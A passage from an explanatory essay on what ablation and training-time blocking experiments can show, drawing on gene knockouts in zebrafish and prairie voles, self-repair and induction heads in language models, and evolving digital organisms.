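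El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) found in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* that the destruction of a mutated gene's mRNA, rather than the lack of its protein, raises the activity of related genes. mRNA is the copy of a gene that a cell uses to build the protein. Many knockout mutations put a stop signal too early in the mRNA, and the cell destroys mRNA with this fault.

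Several experiments support the idea that destruction of the faulty message, rather than loss of the protein, triggers the response. Injecting mutants with the normal message, which should restore the protein, did not reduce the response. Two mutants that had early stop signals but destroyed little or none of the message showed no response. Disabling Upf1, a protein the cell needs to destroy faulty messages, stopped the response. Injecting RNA that breaks down quickly produced the response even in normal embryos.

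They then deleted entire genes, or their promoters, so that the cells had almost no messenger RNA to destroy. The related genes mostly failed to respond, and defects appeared that the ordinary mutants did not have. Fish with the whole of *egfl7* deleted had pronounced blood vessel defects. These fish had not received a morpholino, so their defects are good evidence that the healthy mutants had been compensating. However, *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* attributes many mismatches between morpholino and mutant results to the toxic or off-target effects of morpholinos, so researchers have to check each gene separately.

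Two ways of disabling the same gene therefore led to opposite conclusions about whether blood vessels need it, much as zero and mean ablation did for the robot's steering. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* also reports this kind of response in human cells turning into neurons, but only early in the process.

### Voles that bond without the oxytocin receptor

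Prairie voles form lasting bonds with their mates. In earlier studies, drugs that block the receptor for the hormone oxytocin prevented these bonds, and many researchers concluded that bonding depends on the receptor. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this with three lines of voles, each with a different mutation in the receptor's gene. A chemical that normally binds to the receptor did not bind in these voles' brains. After a week with a mate, both males and females still huddled with that mate more than with a stranger, about as much as normal voles did.

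Berendzen and colleagues offer three explanations. The drugs may also act on other receptors, in which case the earlier result was off-target damage. The voles never had the receptor and may have compensated while growing up, whereas the drug studies used adults. Or there may be redundancy, with the receptor for vasopressin, a similar hormone, normally doing the same job.

The drug explanation is incomplete at best. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), cites an experiment that used a genetic knockdown to reduce the receptor in one brain region, the nucleus accumbens. This also disrupted bonding, and a knockdown is unlikely to have the same side effects as a drug.

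The timing of the test partly explains the surprising result. In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025) tested one of the three lines after less time with a partner. Normal females preferred their partner after six hours together and normal males after five days, but voles without the receptor did not. They caught up when females had a full day with their partner and males had a week. Even then, the females were friendlier than normal to unfamiliar males. The same voles are also slower to make friends of their own sex, and the friendships are less stable, according to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships*. So the receptor does contribute to bonding, and a test after a week came too late to detect the delay.

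Something else must eventually produce the bond, but nobody has shown what. The zebrafish mechanism is an unlikely candidate, because Sharma and colleagues found normal amounts of the receptor's messenger RNA in the nucleus accumbens, so the cells there were apparently not destroying it. The vasopressin system does not seem to have become more active either. The gene for its receptor was slightly less active than normal, and the voles had fewer vasopressin neurons in a brain region that supplies the hormone.

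Sharma and colleagues found 1,014 genes in the nucleus accumbens whose activity differed from normal. Some of these changes may compensate for the missing receptor, but others may be further damage, and researchers can't tell which are which from a list of changes. To show that a change compensates, they have to prevent it and see whether bonding then fails.

Berendzen and colleagues propose removing both hormone receptors, and removing the oxytocin receptor only in adults. If adult removal prevented bonding, the lifelong mutants might have compensated during development, or the sudden loss might have disrupted bonding even though bonding doesn't depend on the receptor. Silencing Nif disrupted the finches' song in this way. Researchers would need to test the voles soon after the removal and again some weeks later to distinguish the two explanations.

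Averages can also hide animals that fail to compensate. Long and colleagues found that after five days, some males without the receptor strongly preferred their partner while others strongly preferred a stranger. A male's behavior when he first met his partner predicted which he would prefer. The groups were tiny, with three males of each kind in part of this analysis, and the researchers urge caution. They also say it is still unknown whether losing the receptor causes compensation.

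### Self-repair in language models

Removing an early part of a network can change what later parts do within a single pass, because later parts calculate their outputs from the residual stream, the running total that earlier parts add to. Researchers call this self-repair when it makes up for some of the loss. The network's weights stay fixed, so self-repair differs from compensation in living things, which can involve new connections or changes in gene activity.

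Suppose M adds 4 to an answer's score, and a later part N adds 2.8 more after M's removal than it did before. M's direct effect is 4, but removing it lowers the score by only 1.2, which is its total effect. The difference is the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct} = -1.2 - (-4) = 2.8$$

N can add 2.8 more in two quite different ways, and neither is the same as redundancy. In each of these cases M's direct effect is 4:

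| What N does | N before | N after | Score before | Score after | Total effect of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as a spare throughout | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Takes over | 0 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Stops cancelling M | −2.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

With a working spare, the score falls by the full 4, though the answer may not change if a score of 4 is still enough to win. In the other two cases, the score falls by less than M's direct effect. The formula gives 70 percent self-repair for both, but when N merely stops cancelling M, nothing has taken over M's job. The network has lost M's entire net contribution, which was only 1.2.

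Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model should complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) identified "name mover" attention heads that copy the right name into the answer. When these heads were removed, other heads later in the network, which the researchers called backup heads, began to copy the name instead.

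McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, removing one layer of attention heads made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer.

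"The Hydra Effect" also found that late MLP blocks often lower the score of the model's top-ranked answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is removed. This response and the compensation by later attention layers were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLP blocks lowering the score less. The Hydra metaphor doesn't fit that part of the effect well, since no other layer takes over the work of the removed one.

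In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) asked whether self-repair also happens in ordinary text and when only one head is missing. They removed individual heads from several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, while the models processed text like their training data. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model gave the right word a higher score without the head than with it.

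Some of this repair comes from a step that most researchers had treated as a technicality. Before the model turns its running total into scores, it divides the total by a number $S$ that is proportional to the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the score is

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

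Suppose the right word's score is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The remaining 9.5 is rescaled to 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2 percent rescaling offsets nearly two-fifths of the loss.

However, the rescaling also raises the scores of rival words. If the runner-up started at 7 and the head had no effect on it, its score is now 7.14, and the right word's lead has shrunk from 3 to 2.55. Without the rescaling, the lead would have been 2.5. The lead matters more for the model's choice, and the rescaling has restored only a tenth of what it lost.

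Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but they treat this figure as a rough indication. The ratio for a single word can be extreme, so they capped it between 0 and 100 percent before averaging. The effect's existence is much more certain than its size, because in some Pythia models only this rescaling follows the last layer's heads, and removing those heads still produced self-repair. The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one such head, on the words where it contributed most, rescaling amplified the rest of the total in 91 percent of cases when the replacement was resampled values and in every case when it was zeros.

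Rushing and Nanda traced the other mechanism, the cancelling that McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole MLP blocks, to a few neurons at a time. These neurons lower the right word's score while the head is present and lower it less when the head is gone. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last block, made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases.

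That figure needs some care because the researchers picked the most helpful neuron separately for each word, and the best of 11,008 will often appear to have a large effect. They suspect that around 40 percent of the neurons in the last layer change slightly after a removal, and that many of these changes cancel out. The helpful neurons also vary with the text. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the words examined.

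These models are old and small by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones. But a small drop after an ablation doesn't show that a part contributes little, and this lesson should carry over because it follows from the arithmetic. Researchers can also measure the direct effect, with the final division held fixed too. That measurement combines a missing M with later activity that depended on M, a state the network may never reach by itself, and it leaves out whatever M contributes through its effect on later parts, so researchers need both measurements. Rushing and Nanda think a search for a task's most important heads will usually still work despite partial self-repair, because a few heads matter much more than the rest. Researchers are likely to get the borderline cases wrong.

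### Relearning is a different process

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, without changing the weights. If training resumes after the removal, the weights can change and the network may relearn the behaviour. Similarly, yeast divides so fast that a strain missing a gene can acquire new mutations that make up for the loss.

Removing M brings back docking errors that training had nearly eliminated. If docking still earns reward, further training will strengthen any remaining parts that can reduce those errors. Suppose the robot docks in 31 of 100 runs just after the removal and in 95 of 100 after further training. Other parts may already be compensating in some of the 31 runs, but the rise to 95 is relearning, so it doesn't show that M never mattered.

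The speed of relearning is more informative than the final score. If a new robot needs 20,000 training runs to learn docking and the damaged one needs 200, most of what docking requires must have survived the removal. It might have survived as a spare mechanism, or only as general skills such as recognising beacons and steering. Researchers could distinguish these by training the damaged robot on a task that needs the same skills but doesn't involve chargers, such as parking beside a lamp. If it learns that task just as fast, there is no reason to think it kept a spare docking mechanism.

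Retraining the robot only on deliveries, to imitate the finches' recovery, doesn't reward it for relearning docking. If the retraining does reward docking, any mechanism it produces has docking as its own trained function, but that doesn't show why the original training produced M.

### Why would a network repair itself?

Nobody removes attention heads from a language model in ordinary use, so a mechanism that compensates for their removal seems to use weights for no benefit. Training could select such a mechanism for robustness only if failures occurred during training.

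Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate for failed parts because dropout caused such failures during training. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, because their model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout or skipped layers. Their result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout might still strengthen it. Comparing models trained with and without dropout would test this.

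McGrath and colleagues offer another conjecture, which they call "natural dropout". Gradient descent may occasionally break a part by accident, in which case it would help if other parts could cover for it. Researchers could look for such breakages in copies of the network saved at short intervals during training. Finding them would not be enough to show that training selected for robustness, because gradient descent corrects only errors that have occurred. If a head stayed broken for a while, training would build up another head to do its work. If the first head then recovered, the network would have two capable heads, left over from a past failure. Training would select for robustness only if failures recurred often enough that it kept the second head to cover for them.

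Rescaling comes from a division that the model's designers added to control the size of activations. This division would amplify what remains after a zero ablation even in an untrained network. The architecture therefore explains the effect, just as gravity explains why a flying fish falls back into the sea, so by Williams's rule there is no case for selection.

Compensation by neurons that stop cancelling is also easy to explain as a by-product. Suppose training favours a neuron that lowers a word's score when earlier layers have pushed it too high. If researchers remove a head that was raising the score, the neuron lowers it less. This compensates for the missing head, even though training didn't favour the neuron as a backup.

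Backup heads are the best candidates for selected robustness because they start doing the job of a part that has been removed. But Rushing and Nanda suggest a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the running total is a draft of the answer and many layers each reduce its remaining error. Several heads can copy a name, for example, and usually the earliest one does so and its output stops the later ones from copying it again. If that head is removed, the next one copies the name instead.

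Rushing and Nanda have some evidence for this hypothesis. GPT-2's backup heads also copy names in other kinds of text, even when nothing has been removed. When the researchers gave these heads the running total that the usual name movers receive, they began copying names on the original task too. One head in GPT-2 medium contributed less when the researchers added three times its own output to its input, as if that output marked the job as done. But the hypothesis can't explain every head. Other heads contributed more in the same test, and Rushing and Nanda also observe, without a systematic test, that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous word, don't seem to undergo self-repair.

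If this account of the backup heads is right, their trained function is to copy names wherever an earlier head has not done so, and their ability to replace a missing head is a by-product. Removing a backup head from the intact model should then make the model's predictions worse somewhere in ordinary text, which would not happen if the head served only as a backup.

The quality of the repair also counts against selection for robustness. If training had shaped a mechanism to cover for missing heads, it should restore roughly what each head contributed. The repair Rushing and Nanda found was partial, erratic and sometimes excessive, well short of Williams's standards of precision and reliability. The response in McGrath and colleagues' model was much more regular at layer 23, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the later layers' changes. But nearly all of the response at that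 layer came from blocks that had stopped cancelling, and cancelling in proportion to the head's output would produce the same regularity.

Selection for robustness is more plausible in animals, because mutations do disable genes in nature. El-Brolosy and colleagues describe the zebrafish response as a buffer against them. But the response depends on similarity between gene sequences, not on whether the animal has lost anything it needs. In their mouse cells, at least half of the genes that resembled the disabled one became more active, compared with at most 21 percent of the others. Similar genes often do similar work, so this will often help. However, *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* finds that in worms the response can turn related genes down as well as up, and *Partial sequence identity in a 25-nucleotide long element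 is sufficient* notes that it can make a mutant's defects worse. Selection might still have favoured the response because it helps on average, or it might be a side effect of how cells regulate their genes.

In networks, a more selective version of the dropout comparison could test for selection. Researchers could train one group of models in which one head fails in 5 percent of training steps, a second in which a different head fails equally often, and a third with no failures. They would then remove each of the two heads from the finished models and measure self-repair with the final division held fixed. If repair for each head were strongest in the models where that head had failed, training would have selected at least the extra repair for robustness. If repair were equally strong in all three groups, the by-product explanation would be the better one.

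## Blocking a mechanism during training

To find out whether training depended on a mechanism, researchers have to prevent that mechanism from forming or acting while the network learns. This training-time blocking is the counterpart of an ordinary gene knockout.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, explain why ablating single neurons after training can't replace blocking a mechanism during training. The rest of the network has already adapted to the neuron, so a failure without it may show only that other parts depend on it. Redundancy can also hide the importance of a property that several neurons share.

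### Neurons that prefer one kind of image

Leavitt and Morcos studied class selectivity. Many neurons in an image classifier respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as cats, than to the others, and researchers often treat this as an explanation of how the network recognises cats. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others, then

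$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. Leavitt and Morcos added the network's average selectivity to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

When $\alpha$ is negative, selective neurons raise the loss, so gradient descent moves away from them. A positive $\alpha$ encourages them.

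Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting. On one set of images, penalising selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percent. On another, the penalty could cut selectivity to two-fifths of its usual level without lowering accuracy, and nearly to zero while lowering accuracy by about 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. The penalty might have shifted selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons, so they also looked for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too.

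In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra uses this result to suggest that selectivity might develop early in training and stop mattering later. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't show why selectivity normally develops. Training may favour selective neurons because a small change that makes a neuron respond more to cats lowers the loss immediately, even if a less selective network would do just as well in the end.

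### Structures left over from earlier in training

Saphra has argued since 2023 that researchers rely too much on finished models. *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, compares this to studying animals without considering evolution. Early in training, language models behave much like tables of short word sequences, and they learn longer linguistic patterns later. A part of the model that was useful in the first stage could remain in the second as a vestige, like the human tailbone.

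In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra explains that ablation may fail to expose a vestige, an unused part, because other parts may have become entangled with it, for example by cancelling the noise it produces. Suppose an old part always adds 3 to the score for "the", and a later part has learned to subtract 3. The model would lose nothing if neither existed. But if researchers remove only the old part, the subtraction remains and the model stops writing "the" where it should. They would wrongly conclude that the old part is for producing "the".

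Ablation can also make a part look unimportant even though training relied on it to reach the final solution. Saphra's example is webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal can develop wings.

The prinia of the title is an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each individual. Charles Swynnerton proposed that these markings, which European naturalists had assumed were camouflage, help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Some of the best evidence for this kind of explanation comes from species whose eggs gradually lost their intricate markings after the birds spread to islands without such parasites. Network researchers can also remove the pressure that supposedly maintains a trait and wait to see if the trait disappears.

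In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested whether a well-known structure in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, was a vestige. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link from a verb to its object. Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads did more damage than removing others. But across 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starts, the models whose heads tracked grammar best were no better at grammar than the others.

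The training record gave a clearer picture. About 20,000 steps into training, the heads abruptly began to track grammatical relations. Soon afterwards, the model started to improve at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To test whether the second change depended on the first, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum (\text{attention between grammatically linked words})$$

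When the penalty was applied throughout training, the specialised heads never developed, the model was worse at filling in words, and its grammar stayed poor. These results are averages over three runs. Rewarding the same attention made the heads develop and the grammar improve earlier, but the final model was worse.

This is much better evidence than ablation alone that the model's grammar depends on these heads, but blocking, like ablation, can cause off-target damage. The penalty applies to strong attention between grammatically linked words, whatever that attention is for, and those words are often the most useful for predicting a missing word. The model may therefore have lost access to information as well as a grammatical mechanism. A good control would penalise attention to grammatically unrelated words that are equally close and equally informative.

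The effect also depended on when the block ended. Models penalized for only the first 3,000 steps were better than normal ones at step 100,000, though their advantage faded with longer training. Under the penalty, models improved in a different way at around step 6,000, so Chen and colleagues infer that grammar tracking competes with another useful strategy. Lifting the penalty midway through that improvement gave the worst results. A researcher who tried only one duration could have concluded that the heads were a hindrance or that they were essential, depending on the duration.

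### Removing induction heads from finished models

Researchers have used both ablation and training-time blocking on induction heads, which makes them the best case for comparing the two. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. If a story has mentioned Marta Kowalczyk, an induction head raises the score for "Kowalczyk" at the next "Marta". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which labels each word with the word before it. The induction head can then search for a word labeled "Marta".

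Induction heads often appear suddenly in training, as the loss drops sharply. At about the same time, models get better at in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt without changing their weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads account for much of this ability.

Ablation supports part of that proposal. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave three Qwen2.5 models sequences of random tokens arranged in repeating blocks, then set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. The result is convincing for repeated patterns, but the sequences contained nothing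 else.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether a model relies more on an induction head that is more visible. They trained models of three sizes on ordinary text, and others on the same text mixed with copying exercises, in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appeared twice in a row. All models of a given size were trained with the same amount of compute. At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network but didn't make the models better at learning from examples.

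Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer, or an equal number of random heads, and tested the models on 19 short tasks with ten worked examples each. The last column is the first change minus the second:

| Model | Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Ordinary | −22.6% | +17.0% | −39.6 |
| 0.13B | With copying | −4.9% | +7.3% | −12.2 |
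| 0.5B | Ordinary | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.4 |
| 0.5B | With copying | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.1 |
| 1B | Ordinary | −19.5% | −4.0% | −15.5 |
| 1B | With copying | −14.5% | −2.6% | −11.9 |

Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random ones in every row. Sabry and Belz also conclude that models trained on ordinary text depend more heavily on a few induction heads, while the copying exercises produce spare ones. The third column supports this at every size, but the 0.5B result reverses when we subtract the effect of random removals. The measurements are also noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest model improved its score by 17 percent. The claim about spare heads needs more support. The safer conclusion is that we can't tell how much a model relies on a head from how clearly the head copies.

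### Training without induction heads

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran both tests on the same small network. In each trial, the network received two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and had to output its label. The labels changed at random between trials, so the network could only succeed by using the labels given earlier in that trial. It reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree.

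Removing the strongest of the eight heads lowered accuracy by about 1 percent, and removing any other made almost no difference. These effects were small because the heads were redundant, not because none of them mattered much. When Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest head, accuracy was still about 98 percent, and the seven weaker heads together did equally well without it.

Next, they retrained the network from the same starting weights eight times, each time leaving a different head on and switching off the other seven throughout training. Each head could learn to solve the task almost perfectly by itself, but learning took longer. The network therefore doesn't need any particular head, or more than one, to learn the task, though the extra heads seem to speed up learning.

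Blocking all induction heads in a normal language model is harder, because most attention heads could become one. Two groups tried to do this by removing the reward for copying. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed how much individual words counted towards the loss of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. They gave words that mostly completed a phrase from earlier in the text a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each weight. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at a weight of 0. They formed sooner at weights of 2 and 4. Normal models had one or sometimes two induction heads, while models trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

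Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, blocked a mechanism while training a billion-parameter model, using a method they call HAPAX. Whenever the current word and the one before it had appeared together earlier in the text, they left the model's prediction out of the loss. This excluded 31.7 percent of the training tokens from the loss, although the model could still read them.

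By the end of training, the HAPAX model repeated random sequences with 66 percent lower accuracy than the normal model. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads scored high for attending to the word after an earlier match, as did one head in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues also trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the normal model and 13.3 percent for HAPAX, so having less to learn from did not cause the difference.

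The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying. For example, a prompt might list Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ask about Egypt. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5 percent, barely below the normal model's 20.6. In some tasks, the right answer could appear among the examples, so a model could score by copying it. When the researchers prevented this, HAPAX scored 22.1 percent and the normal model only 15.1. The normal model had apparently been copying some of its answers.

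So a model can learn to generalise from examples without the usual burst of induction heads. The evidence is limited because the main comparison uses one training run per method, the scores are low, and HAPAX still copied a little. But two further runs with different random seeds showed similar trends, as did a larger pair of models.

### Reading the two tests together

Ablation and training-time blocking of a mechanism M can each hurt a behaviour B or leave it intact, which gives four combinations:

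| | Blocking M in training hurts B | Blocking M in training doesn't hurt B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing M afterwards hurts B | The finished network needs M, and training found no good substitute. Example: induction heads and copying | The finished network relies on M, but training can find another way. Possible example: induction heads and learning from examples |
| Removing M afterwards doesn't hurt B | Training needed M to reach B, but the finished network can do without it. Example from evolution: webbing and flight | Neither training nor the finished network needs M. Example: a weaker head in Singh and colleagues' network |

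Ablation is most likely to mislead in the top right cell. Removing induction heads from Sabry and Belz's models hurt performance on short tasks, while HAPAX did about as well as a normal model on an overlapping set of tasks. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, a network that develops induction heads during training comes to use them for tasks it could have learned to do another way. An entangled vestige would produce the same pair of results.

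In the bottom left cell, M may have been a temporary support. But researchers can get the same combination when no head was temporary, if they remove one head after training but block all of them during training. Copying would survive the removal because other heads can also do it, but fail under the block. To rule this out, both tests have to target the same M.

Researchers also have to specify when they measure B. Switching off seven heads made Singh and colleagues' network learn more slowly but didn't lower its final accuracy. If accuracy had been measured halfway through training, the same block would have appeared to hurt.

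Even a result in the top left cell shows only that the network needs M for B, not that training selected M for B, or selected it at all. Singh and colleagues trained a network that received its images through another network, which had already learned from photographs. Removing that image network would ruin performance, and training without the character images would fail. But Singh and colleagues kept the image network's weights fixed throughout training on the labelling task.

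The same point applies to a mechanism that training did build, as in the delivery robot example. Suppose M formed because it helped the robot reach pick-up counters, as in the robot's second possible history. If researchers had blocked M from the start, the robot would not have learned to approach beacons, so it would have failed to dock in the new building. Both tests would hurt docking, even though training never selected M for docking.

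The right-hand column doesn't rule out selection either. Wang and Murfet also trained networks to judge whether a string of brackets was properly nested. Their training examples left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so counting brackets worked just as well as checking the nesting. On the missing strings, which only a nesting rule gets right, 100 normally trained networks averaged 31 percent accuracy. Most of them counted brackets, and some checked the nesting.

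Wang and Murfet then added training examples that were nearly nested, which made the nesting rule harder to learn. All 100 retrained networks counted instead, so training does not require a nesting mechanism. But when a normal network did learn to check the nesting, that mechanism gave it the right answers during training. This is presumably why the mechanism developed, even though counting could have taken its place.

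### What would support the fourth premise

Premise 4 is that training built or kept M because M produced B. Researchers could support this premise by showing that, as M grew, it lowered the training loss by producing B, and that training restores M if they remove it.

For the first, researchers can add up M's share of the improvement over the whole of training. Let $L_B$ be the loss on the training examples where B matters, such as words that the model could predict by copying. If weight $w_i$ changes by $\Delta w_i$ at step $t$, then

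$$\text{credit}_M = -\sum_t \sum_{i \in M} \frac{\partial L_B}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i$$

Suppose the loss on copyable words falls by 0.50 while an induction head is forming, and the head's weights earn 0.30 of that. If they earn only 0.01 on all other words, copying is the obvious candidate for what the head was built to do. (These numbers are invented.)

The credit is hard to divide when parts depend on each other. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which three quantities have to multiply to the right answer. In its simplest form the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, and gradient descent pushes $a$ upwards with a strength of

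$$(1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three start at 0.1, the push on $a$ is about 0.01. All three barely change for a long time, then grow together, and the loss suddenly drops. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the push on $a$ is 0.9.

Induction heads seem to form in a similar way. Singh and colleagues "clamped" some parts of the mechanism, holding them at their ideal values from the start of training, and watched how the rest developed. They identified three interacting parts: labelling each item with the one before it, finding the match, and copying the answer. When they clamped the other parts, copying improved smoothly from the start, and matching improved almost as smoothly. Most of the credit for each part therefore depends on the others being present, so it is safer to credit the whole mechanism than a single head.

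Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, tracked how an induction head forms in an even simpler transformer. They proved that, under idealised conditions, 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training. Only three grew large. These three make up an induction head, and the loss fell as they grew. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero during training, the head formed in much the same way, if anything slightly faster. This is very strong evidence that the head lowered the loss as it grew, though in a network whose only task was to look up a label.

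In a model with many tasks, a high credit does not establish that M grew because it improved B. M might have grown because of its effect on other examples and improved B as a side effect, just as the addition network learned sums it never saw in training. To rule this out, researchers can change the examples that reward B and see whether M's growth changes.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested how training data affects the formation of induction heads in Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how strongly each piece of training text pushed a head towards becoming an induction head, then deleted or duplicated the most influential pieces, at most a tenth of the total. Deletion delayed the induction heads and duplication brought them forward, while doing the same to random pieces had no such effect. The influential text was full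 of repetition, including XML, LaTeX and strings like "AczgAczgAczg", as we would expect if training builds these heads for copying.

The heads eventually became about as strong even without the most influential text. They also kept developing during a stretch when the researchers ignored 95 percent of the training examples. Ordinary text in general evidently trains the heads to copy, since so much of it repeats.

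*Mechanistic Data Attribution* also reports that in-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, and treats this as evidence that the heads drive it. Its score for in-context learning was based on how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the first 50. In the HAPAX study, Şahin and colleagues found that a very similar measure mainly reflects copying. When they calculated it only on tokens that a model could not have copied, the normal model no longer showed a sudden improvement. The heads could therefore raise the score without causing the ability to generalise from examples.

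Random starting weights may also influence which head becomes an induction head. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a partly trained layer, containing previous-token information, into an untrained model. Some of the later heads immediately attended a little more to the right places, and these heads were among those that did so most strongly at the end of normal training. Their starting weights apparently gave them an advantage. Copying may therefore explain why the model has an induction head without explaining why this particular head became one.

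Testing the second finding, that training restores M, requires a different experiment. Researchers would reset an induction head's weights to random values in two copies of the model, then resume the original training in both, but exclude copyable words from the loss in the second. If the head returned only in the first copy, training would be maintaining it for copying. If a different head took over, training would favour copying but not this particular head. As with any relearning, the behaviour could return through a different mechanism, so the researchers would have to check which part of the model produced it.

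Either finding can hold without the other. A vestige lowered the loss when it grew, but restoring it would no longer do so. A part that formed by accident and later became useful would show the reverse. A mechanism's failure to return is weaker evidence than its return, because some structures may form only at certain times in training. When Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress BERT's grammar-tracking heads for too long, the heads failed to develop properly even after the penalty ended.

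### Digital organisms with complete family trees

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) compared knockouts with a full history of selection in short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processing time. Programs earned extra time for performing logical operations on numbers, and harder operations earned more. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they match.

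The operation EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations where simpler operations also earned rewards. It never evolved in another 50 populations where only EQU earned a reward. The simpler operations had evidently provided steps towards EQU.

The team analysed one successful population in detail. Its first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. An ablation study would identify only those 35 instructions. The researchers also had every ancestor of the program, so they could measure how each mutation affected reproduction when it first appeared. Of the 111 steps from the original ancestor, 45 were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful.

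One of the harmful mutations came just before EQU appeared and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The program's offspring acquired one more mutation and could perform EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in this offspring, EQU disappeared. A knockout would correctly identify the changed instruction as necessary for EQU, but selection had not favoured the change when it arose. Selection strongly favoured keeping it afterwards, because any descendant that lost it would also lose EQU and the large reward for performing it.

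Saved copies of a neural network can provide a similar record, but it is harder to interpret. A step in the programs' ancestry usually changed a single instruction, and the researchers could run the program before and after the change. A training step changes nearly every weight at once, so researchers studying a network would have to estimate how much of the improvement came from M.
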